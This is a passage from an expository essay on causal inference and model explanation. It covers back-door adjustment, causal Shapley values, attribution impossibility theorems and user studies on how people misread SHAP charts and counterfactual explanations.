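| Light users who reported a bug | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Light users who did not | 400 | 200 | 50% |

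Overall, 77% of the customers who reported a bug renewed, compared with 58% of the others. But among heavy users and light users separately, the renewal rate is 5 points lower for those who reported a bug. The overall rate is higher for customers who reported a bug because 80% of them are heavy users, who mostly renew anyway.

Now suppose the company could make every customer report a bug without changing anything else about them. Half would still be heavy users, so the renewal rate would be the plain average of 85% and 45%, which is 65%. If nobody reported a bug, it would be 70%. Let X be reporting a bug, Y renewal and Z usage. Pearl's back-door formula expresses this calculation:

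P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

The observed rate is a similar sum:

P(Y | X = x) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z | X = x)

The observed rate for X = 1 and the back-door formula differ only in how they weight heavy and light users. The observed rate uses their shares among people who reported bugs, 80% and 20%, while the formula uses their shares among all customers, 50% and 50%. The name "back-door" comes from causal diagrams, which have an arrow from each cause to its effect. Usage has arrows to both reporting and renewal, so one path from reporting to renewal starts by going backwards along the arrow from usage to reporting.

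The formula gives the right answer only if Z blocks every such back-door path and contains no effect of X. If company size also affected both reporting and renewal, adjusting for usage alone would leave some of the bias in place. If some customers stay because the company fixed the bug they reported, the fix is an effect of reporting, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect that the analyst wants to measure. Every usage group must also include customers with and without reports, or there will be no data to estimate one of the rates in the sum.

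When the analyst adds a bug report to a customer's record and reruns the model, the result depends on the model's features. A model trained on bug reports alone will learn renewal rates of 77% with a report and 58% without, so adding a report raises the score by 19 points. In a model trained on both usage and reports, adding a report lowers the score by 5 points. Each result correctly describes its model, but only the second matches the actual effect of a report on renewal. The analyst needs to know what affects renewal to tell which result to trust.

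The SHAP library's documentation includes *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues at Microsoft. It warns against assuming that a tool that finds informative features has also found the ones decision makers should manipulate. The article illustrates this with simulated subscribers, in an example much like the one above, and proposes double machine learning as a remedy.

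This method uses two auxiliary models that take the confounders as input. One predicts how likely each customer is to report a bug, and the other predicts how likely she is to renew. The analyst subtracts each prediction from what the customer did and measures how the two remainders vary together. The analyst usually trains the auxiliary models on one part of the data and computes the remainders on another, so that overfitting does not distort them.

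In the example, the predictions for a heavy user are 0.80 for reporting a bug and 0.86 for renewing. Heavy users who reported a bug have remainders of 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 for reporting and, on average, 0.85 − 0.86 = −0.01 for renewal. For heavy users who did not, the remainders are −0.80 and +0.04. The corresponding pairs for light users are (0.80, −0.04) for those who reported a bug and (−0.20, +0.01) for those who did not. All four pairs lie on a line with slope −0.05, which is the true effect.

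With two groups of customers, this method is unnecessary because the table already shows the result. It is useful when there are fifty confounders with complicated effects, because flexible models can adjust for them. But the analyst must still choose the confounders. If the company has no record of usage, both auxiliary models predict the same value for everyone, and the slope is +0.19.

### Testing a claim about the model

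Causal questions about a model are unusually easy to answer, at least in principle. Watson lists the standard obstacles to causal knowledge: the future may not resemble the past, there may be unknown confounders, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person under a different treatment. None of these applies to a model that does not change, involves no randomness and takes little compute to run. Jack's doctor can see what the model would diagnose if only his heart rate were different, and no clinical trial could give her that comparison.

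Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this to defend marginal Shapley values. They distinguish the true features of a customer from the values that someone feeds to the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an intervention on the input separates them, as when someone types a bug report into the record of a customer who never made one. Typing it does not turn her into a heavy user. The other inputs therefore keep their usual distribution, and the expected output under the intervention is exactly the marginal value function:

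E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Janzing and colleagues make only one causal assumption, that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program. They don't need to know how usage and bug reports affect each other in the world. They conclude that conditional values are the wrong way to drop a feature. On this view, KernelSHAP's shortcut was right even though its definition was mistaken, so researchers who tried to "improve" the shortcut made the method worse. The argument is sound but covers only questions about the algorithm.

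Marginal credit is still an average over many interventions, most of which produce inputs far from the case in question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this averaging makes marginal credit unreliable even for claims about the model. The theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over a baseline, which can be the training data or a single reference case. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if each feature in a model that sums functions of one feature each gets the credit that its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which sums the model's slopes along a line from a reference case to the case being explained.

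A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Take x = 0 as the reference case and x = 1 as the case to explain. Completeness forces the credit to be f(1) − f(0), whatever the function does elsewhere. Here are three models that all have f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1:

- the first rises steadily, with a slope of 1 everywhere;
- the second rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls with a slope of −1;
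- the third rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays flat from there on.

Every complete method gives the feature a credit of 1 in each model. But raising the feature slightly above 1 increases the first model's score, decreases the second's and leaves the third's unchanged. A credit of zero is no more informative, because a function can climb steeply and return to its starting value at x = 1. Because of linearity, the same construction can be applied to one feature of a large additive model without changing the other features' credits.

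Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a hypothesis test. A user looks at the credits and has to decide between two kinds of behaviour near the case, such as a score that rises with the feature and one that falls. They measure how often she is right under each kind of behaviour, using the model of that kind on which she does worst, and add the two rates. Someone who ignores the credits and picks the second kind with probability p is right at rates of 1 − p and p, which add up to 1. No rule that uses only the credits from a complete and linear method can guarantee a higher total.

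The theorem also requires a model class rich enough to contain many piecewise linear functions, a condition that neural networks of moderate size meet. The feature must be able to take more than a few values, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. So the theorem doesn't cover the renewal model, which has two yes-or-no features, but it does cover many of the situations in which people use these methods to find recourse or to check whether a model relies on something it should ignore. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results, an inference that is invalid in general.

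Bilodeau and colleagues find that the methods can also fail on average over randomly drawn polynomial models, and in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. These findings address the objection that people explain trained models, not the worst model in a class. The credits could still be a good guide to particular models, but a reader can't tell from the credits whether a given model is one of them.

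According to the same paper, attributions correctly identify a model's behaviour if the model is linear. If the question concerns a very small change, the model's slope at the case gives the answer and doesn't depend on any baseline. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on the changes that matter. An applicant who wants to know whether a larger deposit would help needs only the model's output for a few larger deposits. Such a narrow question takes few runs. With 10 features and 20 values of each, changing one feature at a time takes about 200 runs, while trying every combination would take about ten trillion.

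The theorem shows that a user can infer little from attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP's do. Sarpong and Commey misreport it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

A later preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), comes closer to that summary. It proves, with a computer-checked version of the proof, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The central argument takes four lines and requires only that several equally good models rely on different features. If one model relies more on waist circumference and another more on BMI, a faithful ranking has to differ between them, so it can't be stable. Leaving the two features tied avoids the contradiction, which is a further reason to report them as a group.

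Rerunning the model is also less conclusive when the feature in the claim isn't an input. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, but a radiologist wants to know whether an enlarged heart raises the score. She can't change the heart and leave the rest of the X-ray as it was, so she compares images with and without enlarged hearts. If the sickest patients have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, the two sets will also differ in image quality, and the classifier may respond to that. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* criticises existing methods for assuming no such confounding between features and predictions. Testing these claims about a model therefore requires some of the same precautions against confounding as testing claims about the world.

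### Methods that add a causal diagram

Some explanation methods try to reach the world by taking causal assumptions as an additional input. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Tom Heskes and three colleagues keep the Shapley formula and change the value function to

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

This looks like Janzing and colleagues' expression, but the intervention now changes the customer instead of her record. If the company turns light users into heavy ones, those users will also report more bugs, and the value function includes that change.

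The renewal model with both features shows how much an explanation depends on the diagram. A heavy user who reported a bug has a score of 85%, which is 17.5 percentage points above the average of 67.5%. The table gives the split of these 17.5 points.

| Value function | Usage | Bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +20.00 | −2.50 |
| Conditional | +13.25 | +4.25 |
| Causal, if usage affects reporting | +19.25 | −1.75 |
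| Causal, if reporting affects usage | +14.00 | +3.50 |

The last two rows use the same model, customer and data. They differ only in the assumed direction of one arrow, which determines whether the bug report counts for or against renewal. If a confounder replaced the arrow, the causal credits would equal the marginal ones. The analyst can't use the correlation between usage and reporting to choose between these three diagrams, because all of them allow the same correlation. Heskes and colleagues show this with four causal structures that produce identical data but different credits.

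The table also bears on the dispute over value functions. Like Chen and colleagues, Watson thinks the choice depends on the question, and he recommends marginal measures for questions about the model and conditional ones for questions about the system. He is right about marginal credit. But the bug report's conditional credit is positive, although reporting a bug actually lowers the chance of renewal in both groups. Watson adds that discovery also requires a structural causal model, and in this example only the causal model gives the correct direction of the effect.

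Causal Shapley values also separate direct from indirect effects. In the third row, usage has a direct effect of +20.00 and an indirect effect of −0.75, because heavy users report more bugs, which slightly lowers their scores.

Heskes and colleagues demonstrate the method on bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They compare two days in 2012, 10 October and 3 December, which were both about 13°C and had similar predictions of 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Those predictions are low for October and high for December. Marginal credit explains both almost identically, by temperature. Causal credit also gives a share to the season, so its explanations of the two days differ. To compute causal credit, the researchers had to specify that the calendar affects the weather, and that the correlations among the weather variables come from mutual influence and not from a hidden common cause. They also assumed that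 all features jointly follow a normal distribution. The calendar's effect on the weather is beyond dispute, but few business or medical datasets have such an obvious causal direction. The researchers leave it to user studies to determine whether readers understand the resulting explanations better.

In a presentation, Bucur (2025), one of the method's inventors, lists later extensions, including work that uses an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM to learn the whole causal diagram from data. The algorithm infers the directions of the arrows from the shapes of the distributions, assuming that effects are linear, the noise is not normally distributed and no confounder is missing. An analyst who uses it therefore relies on these assumptions instead of an expert's.

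Even with a correct diagram, causal credit explains the prediction, not the outcome. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020), which proposes a similar extension of Janzing and colleagues' work, gives an example with lung cancer. A genotype raises the risk of cancer, cancer causes chest pain, and a model predicts cancer from the genotype and chest pain. Recording chest pain raises the model's output, so chest pain has a causal effect on the prediction, but relieving the pain would not cure the cancer. Part of the genotype's credit comes from its indirect effect on the prediction, through the cancer and the pain it causes.

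Partial dependence plots are more closely connected to causal inference. To draw one, a program sets a feature to the same value in every case, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, observe that this calculation is the back-door formula with all of the model's other features as Z. For the renewal model with both features, the plot shows 70% without a bug report and 65% with one, which are the true rates under intervention.

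They give three requirements for reading the plot causally. The model must predict well, a causal diagram based on knowledge of the field must show that the other features satisfy the back-door conditions, and the analyst needs a suitable plot. The second is hard to meet because none of the other features can be an effect of the plotted one, and developers usually include every feature that improves accuracy, even if it is an effect.

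Accurate predictions don't show that changing an input would change the outcome, because the outcome may cause the input. In one of Zhao and Hastie's examples, a teacher uses students' grades to estimate how many hours they studied. The estimates may be accurate, but giving a student a few extra points won't change how long she studied.

Zhao and Hastie's first real application uses the Boston housing data to ask how air pollution affects house prices. They assume that pollution affects none of the other features and that those features block every back-door path. In the plots for three kinds of model, prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. They leave open whether the drop is causal, and acknowledge that the causal diagram rests on their own judgement. The assumption that pollution affects none of the other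 features is doubtful, because those features include the percentage of lower-status residents, and pollution may well influence who moves to an area.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, try to rely on less prior knowledge. They switch a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1 in every case and average the change in the model's output. This average equals the difference between the two ends of a partial dependence plot. They prove that, under four conditions, it is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome. The model must reproduce the probabilities in the data precisely, the independences in the data must match those in the causal diagram, there must be no unrecorded variables, and no feature may be an effect of the outcome. The analyst therefore needs to know only which features come before the outcome.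 For example, a biologist who knows that genes affect a protein does not need to know how the genes affect each other.

The condition about unrecorded variables is the most likely to fail. Cheng and colleagues show that the method can still work, with some false positives, if each unrecorded cause has a recorded cause or effect of its own. They accept a recorded effect, which they call a proxy, as a substitute for the cause. In the renewal example without usage data, the bug report is a proxy for usage, and its average effect on the model is +19 points. By their standard this is a success, because the model reflects a real mechanism. That standard suits their aim of helping experts judge whether a model is trustworthy, but a manager who encouraged bug reports because of this result would lose customers.

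### Testing a claim about the world

All of these methods assume the diagram is correct, so a causal belief about the world needs evidence from another source. The available tests differ in what they can refute.

A randomised trial can refute the most claims. The company can't make customers report bugs, but it can show a prominent "report a bug" button to a random half of them. Suppose 70% of that half report a bug, compared with 30% of the rest, and the button affects renewal in no other way. If reporting lowers the renewal rate by 5 percentage points, the rate should be 2 points lower in the half with the button. If the 19-point difference in the original data were the effect of reporting, the rate should be 7.6 points higher in that half. A clear result either way would refute one of the claims, even if there are confounders nobody has thought of, because the company assigned the button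 at random. To detect a 2-point difference reliably, it would need about 8,600 customers in each half.

A trial has limits too. It measures an average effect, as Watson emphasises, since nobody can be in both halves. An average loss of 5 customers in 100 could mean that reporting drives 15 away and persuades 10 others to stay. This trial measures the effect on customers who report a bug only if the button is prominent, and they may differ from those who would search for a contact form. Some trials would also never pass an ethics committee, such as one that sent home a random half of asthmatics with pneumonia.

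In a natural experiment, something other than the researcher assigns the treatment in a way that resembles chance. For example, an app update might accidentally hide the button on one brand of phone. Comparing renewals across brands can then refute the same claims as the trial, but only if owners of the two brands would otherwise have renewed at similar rates. The company can partly check this by comparing the owners' usage and renewal rates before the update, but differences it never recorded could still explain the result. For pneumonia, researchers could compare asthmatics who arrived when intensive care was full with those who arrived when it had free beds. If both groups died at the same low rate, that would be evidence against the intensive-care explanation of the asthma pattern.

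Adjustment, by the back-door formula or by double machine learning, is weaker because it can refute a claim only if the list of confounders is complete. In the renewal data, adjusting for usage turns +19 into −5, which is strong evidence against the claim that reporting helps. Someone can still reply that another confounder would turn it back. Sensitivity analysis puts a number on this reply. In the simplest case, where the effects add up, a hidden yes-or-no factor distorts the difference by

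bias = γ × δ

where γ is the factor's effect on renewal and δ is how much more common it is among people who reported bugs. Usage has γ = 0.40 and δ = 0.60, which gives a bias of 24 points and accounts for the whole gap between +19 and −5. A factor that is only 30 points more common among those people would need to change renewal by 63 points to explain away the original 19. The analysis can therefore rule out weak confounders as the full explanation, but whether a strong one exists is a matter for people who know the customers.

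On its own, an expert's causal diagram can refute very little, though it sometimes implies a pattern that can be checked against data. Suppose an expert believes that usage affects renewal only through bug reports. Heavy and light users who didn't report a bug should then renew at the same rate, and their actual rates of 90% and 50% show that she is wrong. But if her diagram has arrows between all three pairs of variables, it implies no such pattern, so no table of renewals could contradict it. The stronger tests still need a diagram. Adjustment depends on it entirely, and even the trial relies on a small part of one, the missing arrow from the button to renewal, which means that the button has no direct effect on renewal.

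This order applies to tests that are equally well done. A small trial that loses half its participants may rule out less than a clean natural experiment. Watson also notes that several philosophers and statisticians dispute the special status of trials.

### Opacity and link uncertainty

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2020 that what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it models, is a greater obstacle to understanding than the size and complexity people often blame. The renewal example supports her. The model is four percentages, small enough to memorise, but if the analyst doesn't know why heavy users renew or what else affects them, she can't say whether bug reports help or hurt renewal. A trial could establish the effect of the button even if nobody had examined the company's neural network.

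Watson accepts that link uncertainty matters but replies that even strong evidence for the link leaves a difficulty. A person who asks why the model gave an output may be asking about the model or about the world, and an explanation that is right about one can be wrong about the other.

The pneumonia project suggests another reply. One of its models was readable enough to show the asthma rule, and without that model the researchers would not have known to ask whether asthma really protects patients. A neural network trained on the same records could have contained the same pattern without anyone knowing there was a claim to test. Sullivan's argument is convincing once a specific causal belief has been identified, because what the belief then lacks is evidence about the world. Before that, opacity can prevent people from finding out which beliefs their model would lead them to act on.

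## Do people mistake correlated features for causes?

Some people mistake correlated features for causes, but it is hard to say how many because in most experiments researchers ask users about the model instead of the world. The experiments do show that people often draw conclusions an explanation can't support, and rarely notice doing so.

The renewal model illustrates three errors that are easy to confuse. Suppose a chart shows that a bug report raised one customer's score. A manager who concludes that bug reports make customers stay has mistaken a cause of the model's output for a cause of what customers do. If she concludes that a bug report raises every customer's score, she has mistaken a local pattern for a general one. The third error is accepting the chart mainly because it fits her existing belief that customers who complain are loyal. She can make all three errors about the same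 chart, but evidence of one isn't evidence of the others.

### Reading a contribution as a direction

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, September 2026) reported interviews with nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The participants looked at the case of Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit and got a score of 31 from a neural network with six features. They saw three explanations, one at a time. A bar chart of Shapley values showed each feature's contribution to the score. A counterfactual explanation gave the smallest set of changes that would lead to a better result. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves showed how Alex's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed.

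After each explanation, the interviewer asked which three features had the biggest impact, whether a given feature had raised or lowered the score, whether a higher value would raise or lower it, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. None of the three explanations answers all four questions.

Everyone used the bar chart correctly for the first two tasks. Four people then used the sign and size of a bar to decide what a higher value would do, and three chose changes for Alex in the same way. One of them said of the features with negative bars, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". This doesn't follow, because a feature's credit doesn't show which way the score would move if the feature changed. This is a mistake about how the model behaves, whether or not the features cause anything in the world.

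The other two explanations led to similar mistakes. Seven people assumed that the features in the counterfactual explanation were the most important. All nine ranked the features' importance by the shape or steepness of the curves. A steep curve means that the score is sensitive to a change in the feature, but the feature may have contributed almost nothing if Alex's value is close to average.

All nine also expected the trends in Alex's curves to hold for other applicants, because they assumed the model treats everyone by the same pattern. They would have been right about a model that adds up one term per feature, but a neural network can combine features so that the same change helps one applicant and hurts another. This is the clearest case of people mistaking a local pattern for a general one, although the evidence comes from nine people.

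Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", a term from software development. An explanation leaves out most of how it was made, but readers need some of those details to know which conclusions they can safely draw. The participants guessed how the explanation worked without realising they were guessing.

An online experiment with 316 people gives a better idea of how common this is. A control group of 108 saw either bar charts or curves, with a short note on what they show, and then answered ten questions about two new applicants. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw bar charts gave that answer 28.7% of the time, and people who saw curves 16.4%. They did much better on the questions the explanation could answer, with 67.6% correct for bar charts. Two of the six unanswerable questions were about applicants in general, so the averages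 for those six mix the local-to-general error with mistakes about direction and importance.

An earlier study found the same result. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 UK participants explanations of a model that predicts the risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other.

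For the settled statements, accuracy was highest (85%) with a map of how two features change the prediction and lowest (50%) with the model itself, written out as a formula or a tree. With a chart of feature importance, it was 68%. For the open statements, counterfactual explanations did best, but only 39% of participants recognised that they couldn't infer the answer, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three answers. The map and the importance chart were the easiest to read but did worse than counterfactuals on the open statements, so clearer explanations may lead people to draw more unsupported conclusions.

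This 2023 experiment also recorded how confident people were. Those who gave a definite answer to a statement that the explanation left open tended to be more confident than those who correctly said they couldn't infer the answer. The difference was statistically significant for two of the four explanations, the importance chart and the written-out model, but not for the map or the counterfactuals.

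### Predicting without causes

People can also use an explanation without forming any belief about causes. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while guessing which of two labels a model would give. Each case had five attributes. Some students saw signed bars, which show the size and direction of each attribute's contribution, while others saw importance scores, which show only the size.

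With signed bars, all the students used roughly the same method. They added up the bars for each label and picked the label with the larger total. With importance scores, they had to work out for themselves which label each attribute favoured. One student remembered from earlier wines that low sulphates went with the first label and high sulphates with the second, then weighted these guesses by the scores. Others tried to recall wines with similar values on the most important attributes. A few looked only at the pattern of scores. One of them chose the first label whenever vinegar taint had a higher score than alcohol, regardless of how much of either the wine contained. Some gave up on the explanation and looked instead at the few attributes that seemed to matter in general.

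Bin Rawshan and colleagues then ran the task online with 335 people and three datasets, on wine, forests and incomes. They inferred each person's strategy by finding which simulated strategy best matched a block of 18 answers. Among people shown importance scores, 37–39% appeared to estimate directions and add up, 18–37% to recall cases that were similar on the important attributes, 22–35% to ignore the explanation, and only 3–7% to rely on the pattern of scores alone. Adding up gave the most correct predictions.

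These shares are rough. The program could match participants only to strategies that the 20 students had used or to guessing, which was the best match for 14%. For people with signed bars, a small general-purpose neural network fit better than the simulated strategies on one of the two measures. The researchers excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension screening, so the remaining participants probably understood the display better than most users would.

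Every one of these strategies can work on correlations alone. A student who remembers the cluster claim that wines with a lot of alcohol got the second label can use it to predict the next label. So a user who predicts a model's outputs well may hold a true causal belief about the model, a false one or none. The students also had little reason to think about causes, because nobody asked them to improve a wine.

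### From the model to the world

People start to look for causes when they want to change something. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 lay people around Vancouver in 2019 about four imagined uses of AI, including pricing a house and predicting one's own risk of diabetes. Participants picked the explanations they found most useful from printed cards, and they chose feature attribution 143 times out of a possible 248.

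Jin and colleagues report that some participants assumed the attributions were causal, usually when they were looking for a way to improve the predicted outcome. One participant saw that body weight mattered more than exercise and decided to change what they ate instead of going to the gym every day. Another wanted to focus on blood sugar because calorie intake had a lower score. In both cases, the participant set aside a feature that affects the one they chose. Exercise can lower body weight, for example, so a model that already includes weight may give exercise a low score even if exercise does a lot of good.

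These remarks are the most direct evidence in any of the studies that people mistake a model's causes for causes in the world, but the evidence is thin. The paper doesn't report how many of the 32 participants reasoned this way. In its scenario, participants wanted to know how to adjust their lifestyle to lower their risk, so they had to come up with an action, and they had the cards in front of them. The researchers had filled in the cards by hand, so there was no real model to be right or wrong about. Some participants may have been repeating what they already knew about diabetes.

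A controlled experiment on causal wording can't answer the question either. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, had 127 people use a simulated app that classified drinkers as over or under the legal limit to drive. During training, participants predicted the app's verdict for each drinker and then saw the correct answer. One group also got causal explanations, such as "John was over the limit because he drank 5 units". A second group got counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 5. A third group got only the verdict. Everyone then predicted the verdicts for new drinkers without help.

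People made more accurate predictions with counterfactual explanations than with the verdict alone, but not more accurate than with causal explanations. They still found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted them more. So a user's preference for one kind of explanation is poor evidence that they learned more from it.

The app calculated its verdicts with the Widmark equation, a standard approximation that uses the amount drunk, body weight, the duration of drinking, gender and whether the stomach is full. Someone who assumes the app's reasons are real causes of intoxication will mostly be right, so her answers won't reveal that she is making this assumption. To detect it, Warren and colleagues would have needed a feature that predicts blood alcohol without affecting it, such as whether the person has booked a taxi. They could then have asked whether cancelling the taxi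 would make the person fit to drive.

### Fitting an explanation to a prior belief

The best evidence on prior beliefs comes from a field experiment reported in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022). It ran in six job centres of a European public employment agency between October 2019 and June 2020. Counsellors at these centres rate each newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. In all six centres, they saw an algorithm's rating, kept or changed it, and stated their confidence in the final rating on a scale from 1 to 5. In three randomly chosen centres, they also saw the six features with the largest Shapley values.

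The researchers used a lasso regression to find the seven features that best predicted the counsellors' final ratings, including age, receipt of a social integration subsidy and earlier long-term unemployment. They treated these as the causes the counsellors had in mind, without asking the counsellors what they believed. They then compared cases in which at least four of the seven were among the algorithm's top six features with cases in which none were. Their regression coefficients imply the following average confidence.

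| Counsellors' features in the algorithm's top six | Explanation not shown | Explanation shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 | 3.63 |
| Four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 |

Wan and colleagues summarise this as a relative gain in confidence of 0.28 points when the explanation matches the counsellor's beliefs. The table shows that, compared with no explanation, a matching explanation raised confidence by only about 0.03 points, while one with no match lowered it by 0.25, so most of the relative gain reflects confidence lost through disagreement. The relative gain shrinks to 0.03 when the comparison group includes every case with up to two matches. Judging by the standard errors, cases with no match were a small minority.

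The result is still in the direction one would expect if prior beliefs influence how people receive an explanation, and the counsellors were making real decisions. However, differences between six centres can easily affect a comparison of three with three, although Wan and colleagues point out that such differences would also have to grow with overlap. The counsellors also made their final ratings after seeing the algorithm's, so the seven "prior" beliefs may partly reflect the algorithm's ratings.

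It's also unclear whether the counsellors made an error. If an experienced counsellor thinks age matters and an algorithm trained on many past cases also gives weight to age, some extra confidence is reasonable. To call this confirmation bias, we would need to know that the matching cases were no more likely to be rated correctly, and the paper doesn't compare the ratings with what later happened to the job seekers. Wan and colleagues also argue that a counsellor who sees "over 56" in an explanation can easily mistake a cause of the algorithm's rating for a cause of unemployment. This is plausible, but they measured confidence, which can't show whether anyone made that mistake.

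### When a causal reading is right

Some answers that these experiments count as misreadings may come from ordinary knowledge. In the 2023 study, one of the open statements for the importance chart was that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart shows only how much each feature matters, so the correct answer was "cannot infer". But many people know that being overweight is associated with diabetes, and the statement may well be true of the model. Xuan and colleagues had asked for answers based on the explanation, so a participant who answered "true" was wrong about what the chart showed, though not necessarily about the model or the disease.

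Knowledge can also keep people from reading an explanation naively. A participant in Jin and colleagues' interviews objected to a curve relating house size to price, because a newer house of 1,000 square feet could sell for much more than an older one of 2,000. In a more important example, the pneumonia project, the asthma rule looked wrong to people who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics. On this view, users supply the causal knowledge that the model lacks, and an explanation only has to show them where to apply it.

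The argument works best when the explanation contradicts something the user knows, because that gives her a reason to look further. It is much weaker when she can explain any result. If bug reports raise the renewal model's predicted chance that a customer stays, a manager can say that people who complain are engaged with the product, and if they lower it, she can say that bugs annoy people. Both stories are sensible, and neither helps her tell which direction is right. Being able to explain a correlation is therefore little evidence that the explanation is true, even for a user who knows the field well.

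It is still unclear how often people's causal readings of explanations are right. To find out, researchers would need to use a task where they know the real effects and ask participants about those effects before and after showing them an explanation. None of the experiments above did this.

### Warnings and guidance

Jin and colleagues suggest warning users that changing an important feature may not change the outcome in the real world. Wan and colleagues suggest training decision-makers in how the algorithm works and telling them not to think of explanations as real causal processes. Neither group tested its proposal.

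Giving people more explanations doesn't seem to be enough to correct their misreadings. After the first round of questions, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi showed their nine interviewees all three explanations on one screen, which together answered all four questions. The interviewees tended to stay with the explanation they liked best. One had ranked the features by the steepness of the curves, thought the bar chart seemed to match that ranking, and took this as proof that steepness measures importance. The interviewees then used a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. It didn't tell them why the earlier explanation had been unsuitable, and several kept their original reading.

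The researchers therefore built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. A language model identifies what the user wants to know and compares it with a written description of what the current explanation can and can't show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot tells the user why. It then runs a method that can answer the question and shows the result next to the original explanation.

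In the online experiment, one group used this chatbot and another used a version that explained the limits but offered no second explanation. Both groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Then, without the chatbot, they took the same test as the control group. The table shows how often each group recognised that a question had no answer in the explanation.

| Explanation | Short note only | Limits explained | Limits explained, second explanation added |
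|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of contributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These are large improvements for about seven minutes of conversation. One might suspect that the chatbots only taught people to answer "cannot tell" more often. But accuracy on the answerable questions rose as well, from 67.6% to 80.4% for bar charts with the full chatbot, which would be unlikely if people had become indiscriminately cautious. The full chatbot also beat the limited one although people spent about the same time on both, so extra time can't explain that difference. (The paper's overall accuracies for bar charts, 49.3% in the control group and 76.0% with the full chatbot, are four to five points higher than its separate figures imply. The separate figures are consistent with one another.)

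The test favoured the chatbot because the chatbot's written descriptions included the misreadings that had come up in the interviews, and the test asked about the same kinds of misreading a few minutes later. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts or carries over to explanations the chatbot hasn't covered. Even with the full chatbot, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The experiment also had no group that got a second explanation without hearing about the limits of the first, so the evidence that a second explanation alone doesn't work comes only from the nine interviews.

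A fixed warning may do little because it doesn't answer the questions people have. A language model classified 77.5% of participants' questions as asking for something the current explanation couldn't provide. With bar charts, the most common of these requests was for what to change, and a warning would only tell people that the chart can't show this. People who used the limited chatbot with bar charts also rated the charts as less detailed than the control group did, so customers may like a company's explanations less if the company is honest about their limits.

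All ten questions were about the credit model. Understanding the model is often enough for an applicant, because she wants to change its score. A doctor or manager wants to change something other than the score, and no one has shown that this kind of guidance stops them from assuming that changing a risk factor will change the outcome. Causal diagrams address that error more directly, but none of these experiments tested whether readers understand explanations that use them.

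## What must be added to a causal belief before it justifies an action?

Two companies can share a causal belief and both be right to act in opposite ways. In the renewal example, reporting a bug lowers a customer's chance of renewing by 5 percentage points. If a renewal is worth $200, each report costs the company an average of $10 in lost renewals. A company that learns nothing useful from the reports should make its "report a bug" button harder to find, while one that saves $50 on repairs for every report should keep the button prominent.

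To get from the belief to a decision, someone has to add what the outcome is worth and what the action costs. The simplest decision rule is to act when

value of the outcome × effect of the action > cost of the action

The effect is how much the action changes the probability of the outcome for a given person or situation. People easily confuse it with the predicted risk, which is what most models output.

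Suppose a doctor has two patients and one course of treatment. Avoiding the bad outcome adds 100 units of value, and giving the treatment subtracts 5.

| Patient | Risk untreated | Risk treated | Effect | Value × effect | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 78% | 2 points | 2 | −3 |
| Second | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 20 | +15 |

If the doctor ranks the patients by risk, she treats the first and loses 3. If she ranks them by effect, she treats the second and gains 15.

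Some cases can be decided from a risk score. At these values, treatment is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 5 points, which is impossible for anyone whose risk is 4%. Ranking by risk also gives the right order if the treatment removes the same share of everyone's risk. If it halved every risk, the first patient's risk would fall by 40 points and the second's by 20. A doctor who always treats the riskiest patients first is making some assumption of this kind, which is a causal belief about the treatment. She needs evidence for it from a trial or one of the weaker tests.

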